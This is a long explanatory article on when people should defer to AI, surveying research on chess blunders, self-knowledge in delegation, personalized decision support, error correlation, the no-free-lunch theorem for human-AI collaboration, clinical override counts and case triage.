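Picking the worst-looking area after seeing the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time in each of ten areas and has 50 scored cases in each. Their lowest score will be about 65% on average, and there is roughly a 13% chance that at least one area will score 60% or lower. If they start deferring in the lowest-scoring area, they may later compare the AI's results with their own unlucky 50 cases and conclude that deferring helped.

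The best protection against mistaking chance for weakness is to identify a person's apparent weak area from one set of cases and test it on another. When there are too few cases for that, a stricter significance threshold helps. With ten areas to compare, dividing the usual 0.05 by ten gives a threshold of 0.005 for each.

### What predicts a chess blunder

Chess offers much longer records, and in some positions the right answer is certain. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these, and a "tablebase" lists the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly. A blunder is a move that makes this outcome worse for the player, for example by turning a certain win into a draw.

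The researchers checked 24.6 million moves from online games with three minutes a side, played mostly by amateurs, and 880,000 moves from international tournaments. They measured difficulty mainly by "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9.

A simple formula roughly matched how often people went wrong. Suppose that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. In a position with blunder potential β, the chance of a blunder is then

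β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The formula fits best with *c* at about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, it gives the online players a 6% chance of blundering and the tournament players 1%. At 0.9, the figures are 38% and 8%.

To compare difficulty with skill and time, the researchers built models that predicted whether a player would blunder. Half the moves in their sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then repeated the test within each of 25 common positions, which removed differences in difficulty.

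| Information in the model | Accuracy across positions | Average accuracy within a single position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% | not applicable |
| Skill (ratings) | 55% | 62% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| Skill and time | not reported | 63% |
| All three | 75% | not applicable |

Difficulty predicted blunders far better than skill or time, which added nothing once difficulty was in the model. A rise of 0.2 in blunder potential increased the blunder rate more than a drop of 600 rating points did, although a player with a 600-point advantage will almost always win. Skill was a more useful predictor when everyone faced the same position. For someone deciding whether to defer, this suggests that the kind of case may predict error better than the person's overall skill.

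Overall skill can even be a misleading guide to who will make a mistake. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not explain this as deliberate risk-taking, because the player already had a certain win.

Blunders became much more common only when players had less than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position, presumably because they were unsure what to do. A person's own hesitation may therefore be a useful warning sign.

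Two features of the study make error look easier to predict than it would be in practice. First, half the moves in the study's data were blunders, and real blunders are much rarer. If only 5% of moves were blunders and a model classified 75% of both blunders and sound moves correctly, only about 14% of its warnings would be right. Second, blunder potential is calculated from the tablebase, which already contains the right answer. A doctor would need a substitute that is available in advance, such as the type of case or how often colleagues disagree about it.

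### From players in general to one player

These models treated all players with the same rating alike. Kleinberg and others later tried to predict the moves of particular people. They started from Maia, a chess program built to predict the move a human of a given rating will play rather than to find the best one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, also tested whether a model could predict blunders, which it defined as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

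*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapted Maia separately to each of 400 players. The personal models predicted a player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version, and they were better on both good moves and serious blunders. Checking which model best fitted 100 of a player's games identified that player among all 400 in 98.3% of cases, and in 98.9% when only the blunders from those games were used. People evidently make mistakes in characteristic ways, so a record of one person's decisions can contain information that a group average does not.

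McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest looking for blunders that are more probable under the personal model than under the general one. Such a mistake is predictable for this player and less likely for others, which is close to what "a weak area" should mean.

However, the personal models did better only for players with long records. For players with 40,000 games, they predicted 58.0% of moves, compared with 52.8% for the general models. For players with 1,000 games, they predicted 49.7%, compared with 52.7%. The researchers suspect that these models had fitted chance patterns in a small sample, which is the error that shrinkage guards against.

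Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed to about 20. Their program compares a new player with well-documented players, starts from a blend of the most similar ones, and adjusts to the new player's own moves. It predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.3% for the original Maia. It predicted 52.5% when it started from players of the same rating instead of the same style. Someone with a short record in another field could similarly shrink their score towards that of colleagues with similar habits instead of the average for the profession.

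Moves are still easier to predict than mistakes. *Otter* (2026), a newer model that accounts for a player's history and the time available, systematically predicts too few blunders, which the paper describes as a limitation of all earlier human-like chess models too. Models of this kind learn to favour the most common human move, and major errors are rare. A model can therefore identify a player from past blunders and still fail to predict when the next one will happen.

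### Whether people know their own weak areas

People wouldn't need to keep a record if they could tell which cases were too hard for them. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* by asking participants to sort 100 photographs into ten categories. Some participants could hand any photograph to an AI. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answers.

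People working alone were right 71.7% of the time, and the AI was right 77% of the time. With the option to delegate, people reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than delegating everything. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have reached 87.0% if the AI had passed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. Combining the two could therefore have beaten either alone, but people could not tell which photographs to delegate. The 2022 article *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* reports the same main result.

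A second experiment suggests that reluctance to use the AI was not the cause. Participants rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and the researchers advised one group to delegate everything below 4. That group delegated 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% in the group without advice, but its accuracy was only about two percentage points higher. When the researchers enforced the rule automatically, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI's accuracy on its own.

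The participants had some self-knowledge. In the group without advice, they were right on 87% of the photographs they kept and rated 4, and on 43% of those they kept and rated 1. Their ratings failed mainly on photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, where average certainty hardly changed with difficulty. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how other people had done, so this does not fully test individual self-knowledge. A dog breeder may rightly feel sure about a breed that almost everyone else gets wrong.

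In a further experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed participants the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. This feedback did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they delegated. But participants were right only about 54% of the time even with the AI available, so many may have been paying little attention.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied people who overestimate themselves. The 249 participants answered difficult logic questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who guessed correctly. The final accuracy of those who guessed too high was 45%, compared with 61% for those who guessed correctly. The AI was right on four questions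 out of six.

Overestimating themselves may well cause people to reject good advice, but rejecting good advice could also cause the overestimate. Someone who ignores an AI that is usually right will get a lower score, so the same guess about their own score is more likely to be too high.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a short tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the correct answers. These participants' average error in estimating their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, a change that was not statistically significant, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

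The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made this second group feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean could explain at least part of both changes. People who happen to do well on six questions are more likely to have guessed their own score too low, and they will probably do less well on the next six whatever happens in between. When the researchers compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant effect on the later questions.

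People did much better in a study by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. The 132 participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, chair and aeroplane. On most pictures they could see how strongly an AI favoured each category. Their accuracy was close to what it would have been if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. Even an AI that was less accurate than the participants improved their results, so they must have overridden many of its mistakes.

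Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know how good they are at it. The participants also had to state their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think harder. Finally, they learned the correct answer each time, so they could work out when the AI was reliable. The last two reasons cannot be enough on their own, since participants in the delegation experiments also rated their certainty or received feedback and still delegated poorly.

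A more important difference between the experiments may be whether people could see the AI's answer. In the successful one, they could check its suggestion against the picture, but in the delegation experiments they had to decide whether to hand over a photograph without seeing its answer. People may find it easier to recognise a good answer than to predict that their own will be bad. If so, people who can check an answer quickly need a fixed rule less, while those who can't should rely on their record more than on their sense of what they find hard.

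Delegation also depends on how accurate people think the AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were more likely to hand over a decision when they were more confident the AI would be right. The effect was largest on a grammar task and weakest on questions about images, where people already delegated a great deal. Even someone who knows their own weaknesses can therefore delegate badly if they misjudge the AI's.

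### Fitting the support to the person

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance helped or harmed a particular radiologist. This suggests that an organisation can't use job titles or years of service as a good substitute for individual records.

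*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns about each person as they work. For every new case, it chooses a form of support, such as an AI's prediction, the consensus of other people or no help at all, and then records whether the person was right. The more successful version finds the most similar past cases and compares the person's error rate under each form of support. It picks the form with the lowest rate, but gives a bonus to forms it has seldom tried so that a few early mistakes do not rule them out permanently.

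The researchers first tested Modiste on simulated people, using error rates measured on real participants. Some of these simulated people needed different support for different kinds of image. For them, Modiste's error rate was 8 percentage points above the best possible policy's. The error rate was 15 points above the best possible when a policy instead chose the support that had suited the majority of ten other people.

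In the experiment with real users, 30 people each classified 100 images. The researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted some kinds of image for the AI and other kinds for the human consensus, so that each form of support was clearly weaker on some kinds. People made significantly fewer errors under the personal policies than under any fixed policy, although each group had only five people.

The other 50 users each answered 60 exam questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Users did better with Modiste than alone, but on average no better than when they were always shown the model's answers. Most users did better with the model, so there was little to gain from withholding it. The main exception was mathematics, the model's weak subject, where Modiste often left strong users to work unaided. Language models have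 since become much better at such questions, so there are even fewer topics on which a person would do better without one.

Personalisation is therefore useful when a person's best source of help varies from one area to another. It also requires the correct answers to be available soon after the person responds. Bhatt and colleagues could score each response immediately, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

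An easier approach is to adapt the style of help to what an organisation already knows about its staff. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) tested a workplace assistant that adjusted its answers to each user's expertise. This moderately improved scores on questions from a certification exam. Non-experts preferred detailed examples and explanations when they were not in a hurry, but benefited less from them under time pressure.

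## When a person and a machine can cover each other's errors

Deferring to an AI where it is stronger will improve a weaker person's results, but letting the AI decide everything might improve them just as much. Dividing cases between them can beat the better of the two only if each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measure the opportunity, Ω, as the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk, R, as the share where the reverse is true.

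The names suit someone who starts from the AI's answers and considers replacing some with the person's. A replacement corrects an error in the Ω cases and introduces one in the R cases.

### What an oracle could gain

Every case with a right-or-wrong answer belongs in one cell of this table, where each letter is a share of all cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | B | Ω |
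| Person wrong | R | N |

The person's accuracy is B + Ω and the AI's is B + R. An oracle, the imaginary chooser that picks the correct answer whenever either party has it, scores B + Ω + R. Its gain over the better party is therefore

(B + Ω + R) − (B + max{Ω, R}) = min{Ω, R}.

No way of choosing between the two answers can gain more than this.

The two accuracies fix only the difference between R and Ω, so they do not determine the gain. If a person is right on 70% of cases and an AI on 80%, R must be 10 percentage points larger than Ω, but Ω can be anything from 0% to 20%.

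| How the errors fall | Ω | R | Both wrong | Oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is right only where the AI is | 0% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| The errors are independent | 14% | 24% | 6% | 94% |
| The two are never both wrong | 20% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues compared panels of three people with a language model on 3,957 safety-related questions. Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. Given that Ω, an oracle that always chose the better of the two judgements would have beaten the model by 12.7 points.

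An oracle may show a large gain that no real rule can achieve. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and its partner answers by tossing a coin. The coin is right on half of the AI's errors, so Ω is 10% and the oracle scores 90%. But nothing distinguishes the questions on which the coin happens to be right, so no real rule could benefit. Any measured Ω includes some lucky guesses like these, especially when there are few possible answers.

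A real rule that hands some of the AI's cases to the person will catch a share *t* of the Ω cases and, by mistake, a share *f* of the R cases. Its gain over the AI alone is *t*Ω − *f*R. With independent errors in the table above, *t* must be more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times *f* for the rule to help. The organiser therefore needs some sign, visible before the outcome, that distinguishes Ω cases from R cases.

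### Correlated errors

For right-or-wrong answers, a correlation φ measures how far two judges' errors coincide. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both judges err on exactly the same cases. If the person's accuracy is *p* and the AI's is *a*, then

Ω = *p*(1 − *a*) − φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*a*(1 − *a*)).

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and language models, compared with 0.60 between those of two models from different companies. Their human panels answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and one of the models answered 65.3% correctly. At those accuracies, if errors were independent, Ω, the share of questions that the partner gets right and the model gets wrong, would be about 22%. A correlation of 0.41 reduces it to about 12%, and a correlation of 0.60 to about 8%. A human partner could therefore correct more of a model's errors than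 another model of similar accuracy could.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found the same pattern with pictures. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people sorting 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same photographs. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every category, and the correct category tends to score higher than the rest. The correlation ρ measures how closely two judges' scores rise and fall together. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

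The model also shows how much a second opinion helps. Let *r* be the typical gap between the correct category's score and the others, measured in standard deviations. Optimally combining two equally good judges multiplies *r* by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. This factor is 1.41 for uncorrelated judges, 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4, 1.08 at 0.7 and 1 at a correlation of 1, where the second judge adds nothing.

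The two judges also need to be about equally accurate. A person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only within a narrow range of accuracy differences. That range would be wider if ρ were zero, though still limited. AlexNet, an older and weaker network, did not always help a person more than a second person would have. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with other pairs, whereas the usual test compares them with the better single judge.

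Correlation between the judges' errors can help when one judge is much weaker than the other. The weak judge's scores then mainly reveal noise that affects both, and a combiner who knows the correlation, ρ, can subtract that noise from the stronger judge's scores. In the model, a higher correlation helps once ρ exceeds the ratio of the weaker judge's gap to the stronger judge's. But the combiner has to learn ρ first, and Steyvers and colleagues estimated it from pictures with known answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies the same approach to people and language models.

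### Areas of advantage

A single correlation describes a whole set of cases, but dividing the cases between a person and an algorithm requires knowing where each is better. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) splits the cases into "regimes", within which each party has a fixed average error, or loss. In each regime, the loss of the two working together is a weighted average of their separate losses, with weight *w* on the person's. This assumption rules out a discussion that leads to a better answer than either party started with.

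If the algorithm is at least as good as the person in every regime, the combined loss can't be lower than the algorithm's in any regime, so it can't be lower overall. The same holds if the person is at least as good in every regime. Complementarity is also impossible if *w* is the same in every regime, because the combined loss is then an average of the two overall losses and can't be below the smaller one. Complementarity therefore requires that each party do better in some regimes and that the person rely on the algorithm more where the algorithm does better.

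In the paper's main example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from patient records. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Half the records are type 1 and half are type 2.

| Version | Doctor's loss, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's loss, types 1 and 2 | Weight on doctor, types 1 and 2 | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
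| Sensible reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Larger advantages | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Type 1 harder for both | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Sensible reliance is not enough in the second version, because the doctor still gives some weight to the worse judge on each type. The same weights work in the third version, where each party has a larger advantage. In the last version, both parties do worse on type 1, so their losses are correlated, but the result is just as good because the gain depends only on how far each party leads the other. The algorithm leads by 0.95 on type 1 and the doctor by 0.45 on type 2, as in the third version.

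The general condition takes one step to derive. Write *h* and *a* for the two losses in a regime, and *H* and *A* for their overall averages, with the algorithm better overall. The combined loss is *A* plus the average of *w*(*h* − *a*), so the pair beats the algorithm when that average is negative. This is the same as

Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*) > (*H* − *A*) × (average *w*).

The covariance on the left is large when the doctor gets more weight in the regimes where the doctor outperforms the algorithm. The right side is the loss from giving any weight to the party that is worse overall. In the third version, the left side is 0.175 and the right side is 0.125, so the gain is 0.05.

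This result explains why a large Ω may be useless. If, on every recognisable kind of case, a person is 70% accurate and an AI is 80% accurate, Ω can still be 14%. But dividing the cases between them by kind gains nothing, because the AI is the better choice for every kind.

The gains are also uneven. Where the doctor is the better judge, combining can't lower the loss, and in the third version it raises the loss on type 2 records from 0.35 to 0.46. If those records belong mostly to one group of patients, that group gets worse diagnoses than it would from the doctor alone. Giving the doctor full control of type 2 records would prevent this.

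### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no rule that chooses between a person and a machine by comparing their confidence on each case is safe, even when both state perfectly calibrated probabilities. An organiser therefore can't safely use confidence to avoid the work of finding where each has the advantage.

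Peng and colleagues consider two or more judges who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A judge alone answers yes above 0.5 and no below it. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a single answer, and its accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. They call a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst judge, whatever the cases are like. This is a much lower standard than complementarity. Yet they show that a reliable strategy must, in effect, always follow the same judge. The only real exception is that it may depart from that judge when another gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

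An invented set of 15 cases shows the difficulty:

| Number of cases | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes on all 9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | no |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes on 2, no on 2 |

Both judges are calibrated. The person gives a 0.9 probability of yes on ten cases, of which nine are yes, and 0.4 on five cases, of which two are yes. The AI's totals are the same. Each judge alone is right on 12 of the 15 cases.

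Following the more confident judge means answering yes on both split cases, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is. Both answers are wrong, so the score is 11, worse than either judge alone. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 on the split cases, which also means answering yes, so the score is the same. Someone who knew that the answer is no whenever the judges split this way would score 13, the same as an oracle.

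Answering no whenever the judges split, with one giving 0.9 and the other 0.4, is not a reliable rule either. Suppose every probability stays the same, but the correct answer is now yes in both split cases, eight of the top nine cases and one of the last four. Both judges are still calibrated, and each still scores 12. But following the more confident judge now scores 13, and answering no on split cases scores 11. Nobody could tell from the probabilities alone which version they faced. The only rules that guarantee 12 in both versions are always following the person and always following the AI.

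The proof generalizes this idea. If a strategy doesn't always follow the same judge, then for each judge, some combination of probabilities makes the strategy go against that judge. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases around each of these combinations. For example, if the strategy is to follow the more confident judge, and the person gives 0.9 while the AI gives 0.4, the strategy answers yes, against the AI.

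1. Create three cases with these probabilities on which the correct answer is no, so that the strategy is wrong.
2. Add 27 yes cases that the person can't distinguish from those three. The person gives 0.9 on all 30, which is calibrated. The AI recognises the 27 with certainty.
3. Add two yes cases that the AI can't distinguish from the original three. The AI gives 0.4 on all five, which is also calibrated. The person recognises the two with certainty.
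4. Count the correct answers. Out of 32, the person gets 29, the AI gets 30, and the strategy gets at most 29.
5. Build the mirror image with the two judges' roles swapped. The person now gets 30, the AI gets 29, and the strategy again gets at most 29.

Each judge is right on 59 of the 64 cases, and the strategy is right on at most 58. With more judges, the same method produces a set of cases on which the strategy does worse than every judge.

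The theorem shows that a strategy will fail in the worst case, but not how often it fails in hospitals or courts, and following the more confident judge did well in the second version of the 15 cases. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of correct answers. Under squared error, averaging the judges' probabilities never does worse than the worst judge. Peng and colleagues say that the result does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers.

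### Ways around the theorem

Combining judgements works well in many other settings, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to two features that their setting lacks. One is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Three such jurors, each 70% accurate, reach a correct majority 78% of the time.

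*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and raise a false alarm on 1% of those who don't. After one positive result, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI err independently, a second positive result raises it to 83.1%. If they always flag the same people, it stays at 6.5%.

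Few organisers can count on a person and an AI making independent judgements when both examine the same scan or file. Wrongly assuming independence can lead to the wrong answer. In the first version of the 15 cases, someone who knew that 11 of the 15 answers were yes and treated the judges as independent would combine estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 into a 69% chance of yes. The correct answer in both cases where the judges disagreed was no.

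The other feature is a record of both parties' answers to the same cases, together with the outcomes. It shows what tends to happen when the person gives a probability of 0.9 and the AI gives 0.4. Separate records of each party's calibration can't replace it, however long they are. Learning-to-defer systems train on joint records of this kind.

An organiser without joint data can still use the theorem's exception, in which one party decides unless the other is certain. This is safe because a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 1 is always right in those cases, whatever anyone else thinks. Meehl's broken leg example comes close, since someone who has seen the plaster cast can be practically certain that the person wearing it will not go to the cinema.

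High confidence short of certainty is not enough to justify letting an AI overrule a person. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives its answer a probability of 0.95 in each of 100 cases and is wrong in five. If the person disagrees with it in exactly those five, the AI will be wrong every time it overrules the person, even though it is right in 95% of the cases overall.

No finite record can prove that a person's overrides are always right. If a person has stepped in 300 times without an error, their true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. That may be good enough in practice, but the person is then relying on ordinary evidence about how their overrides turn out rather than on the theorem's guarantee.

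### Counting the same evidence twice

People who weigh an AI's advice against their own view may assume, without realising it, that the two are independent. A doctor may feel much surer of their reading of an X-ray when an AI agrees with it, although both looked at the same image. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when it makes advice harmful.

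In the model, the person has to estimate a number to which there are many small, equally informative clues. The person's estimate is the average of some of these clues, and the AI's is the average of a second set, which can include some of the same clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but treats the two as independent, so they count the shared clues twice. An organiser who knows that two judges are calibrated but has no joint record of their judgements is in a similar position.

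Precision, written τ, measures how informative an estimate is and grows with the number of clues behind it. If background knowledge has precision τ₀, the person's clues τ_H and the AI's clues τ_A, the person's expected squared error when working alone is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). With the AI's advice, it becomes

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, τ_A is 0.5 and the person already has 80% of the AI's clues. The expected error is 0.50 for the person alone and 0.67 for the AI alone. Combining the two judgements could reduce the person's error to 0.49 if they allowed correctly for the overlap. If they neglect it, their error rises to 0.53, so the advice makes them less accurate even though it contains real information.

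In this model, the AI's advice always helps if the share of its information that is redundant, λ, is less than one half. Above one half, the advice helps only if the AI's precision, τ_A, exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and a less precise AI does harm. With τ₀ and τ_H both at 1 and λ at 67%, the person with the AI does better than either would alone only when the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10. Below that range, the person does better without advice, and above it the AI does better without the person. When λ is 75% or more, there is no such range.

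Amin and colleagues conclude that once an AI is strong enough, it will do better alone than with a person who keeps making this mistake. A person who used the advice correctly would never do worse than the AI. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows. But they have not measured the overlap in any real profession, and their model includes only one human bias.

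Selective deferral also avoids counting shared evidence twice, because nobody merges the two estimates if a rule assigns each case to either the person or the machine. But any information that only the other one has goes unused in that case.

### Corrections in seven clinical studies

Most practitioners still see the AI's answer and then decide for themselves. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out what has to happen for these decisions to be better than those the person or the AI would make alone. They consider cases where the person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision.

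Suppose a person keeps their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The final decisions then differ from the AI's only where the person overrides it, so they are more accurate than the AI's if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. Likewise, the final decisions are more accurate than the person's first answers if correct switches to the AI's answer outnumber mistaken ones, which they call Algorithmic Correction. Complementarity, where the final decisions are more accurate than both the AI's answers and the person's first answers, holds if and only if both conditions are met.

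When the AI is more accurate than the person, a person and AI who together outperform the AI also outperform the person, so Human Correction is enough. An organiser can then judge the whole arrangement just by counting correct and mistaken overrides, which is almost exactly what Meehl proposed.

People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the machine agree on, and the general condition allows for this. The net loss from these changes is the number of correct shared answers the person abandons minus the number of shared errors they correct. For overrides and switches separately, the number of correct ones minus the number of mistaken ones must exceed this net loss.

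These conditions are a form of bookkeeping. Like complementarity itself, they apply only after the outcomes are in, but they show where an arrangement has gone wrong. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of clinical decisions:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides: correct / mistaken | Switches: correct / mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
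| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

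Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy in all seven, but their final decisions beat the AI in only the last three. In the other four, the AI outperformed people, and their overrides were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI is much better than people, it can prevent complementarity by making them less willing or able to correct it.

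The counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four unsuccessful sets, people who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer from the AI kept their own answer 85% to 91% of the time, so they had not stopped correcting the AI. The main problem was under-reliance. People who were wrong at first and then saw a correct answer from the AI kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time, compared with only 19% and 23% in the spinal and colorectal sets.

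Part of the trap is arithmetic. The stronger the AI, the more often it is right when the two disagree, so the same habit of overriding it produces more mistakes. The ulcerative colitis set shows the opposite case. People there kept 66% of their wrong answers, a similar share to the unsuccessful sets, but they were more accurate than the AI to begin with and still came out ahead.

Seven case studies of different tasks can't establish how an AI's strength affects the people who use it. Five of them used a simulated AI. The result for small-bowel lesions was also close to a tie, since mistaken overrides outnumbered correct ones by 14.

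### Choosing between two answers

Selective deferral always ends with either the person's answer or the AI's. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that such a procedure can never achieve complementarity, however well it chooses. In each case, the chosen answer's error is at least as large as the smaller of the two answers' errors. The procedure's average error is therefore at least as large as the average of those smaller errors.

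The oracle's score is the average of the smaller errors, and Ferrario defines complementarity as beating the oracle. Under the usual definition, the pair only has to beat the better single party. For right-or-wrong answers, the two standards differ by exactly min{Ω, R}. In the first version of the 15 cases, each judge scores 12, the oracle scores 13, and someone who knows the joint pattern also scores 13, which counts as complementarity under the usual definition but not under Ferrario's.

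For choosing between answers, the conflict is therefore only about definitions. The theorem gives no reason to expect selective deferral to be less accurate than the usual analysis predicts. Ferrario accepts both standards as legitimate but favours the stricter one, the oracle, for high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, because it exposes cases where a better answer was available and the procedure ignored it. But nobody can use an oracle in practice. An organiser's real alternatives are the person alone and the AI alone, so the usual standard is the right one for deciding whether to divide the cases between them. The oracle is useful for measuring how much improvement is still possible.

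Under either definition, choosing between two answers can't correct a case on which both are wrong. Blending them can if they are numerical estimates. If the true value is 10 and the estimates are 8 and 12, their average is right. Blending doesn't have this advantage for yes-or-no questions. If the correct answer is yes and the two probabilities of yes are 0.6 and 0.8, no value between them is better than 0.8.

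In a given case, a combined probability can be more accurate than both judges' estimates only if it falls outside the range between them. If yes and no were equally likely at the start and the two judges had independent evidence, estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 would together justify about 0.86. People can also reject both answers after looking at a case again. In the colorectal study, they abandoned an answer they shared with the machine 418 times, which corrected 245 errors and introduced 173.

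## Choosing which cases the machine decides

Once an organiser has scored a person and an AI on the same cases, they need to use the scores to decide who should handle each new case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat this as a problem of allocating work in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They argue that comparing average scores pushes people towards automating everything or nothing, when it is often best to automate only some cases, even if the algorithm is much better overall.

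### Allocating cases and effort

For each case *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the algorithm's expected error and *f*(*x*, *k*) the expected human error when people spend *k* units of effort on it. A unit could be ten minutes of a doctor's time or one more doctor's opinion. The organiser has a budget of *B* units and splits the cases into a set S for the algorithm and a set T for people. The aim is to minimise

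(sum of *g*(*x*) over S) + (sum of *f*(*x*, *k*) over T),

while spending no more than *B* units on T.

An exact solution would require knowing the human error on every case at every level of effort. Raghu and colleagues simplify the problem by giving every case in T the same effort. Each case then has a triage score, *f* − *g*, which is the expected error avoided by giving it to the algorithm. The organiser ranks the cases by this score, gives the highest-scoring share to the algorithm, and tries different sizes for that share.

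An invented set of 100 cases shows how this works:

| Cases | Human error rate | AI error rate | Triage score (points) | Expected human errors | Expected AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 2% | +8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 15% | 40% | −25 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| All 100 | 10.5% | 8.2% | | 10.5 | 8.2 |

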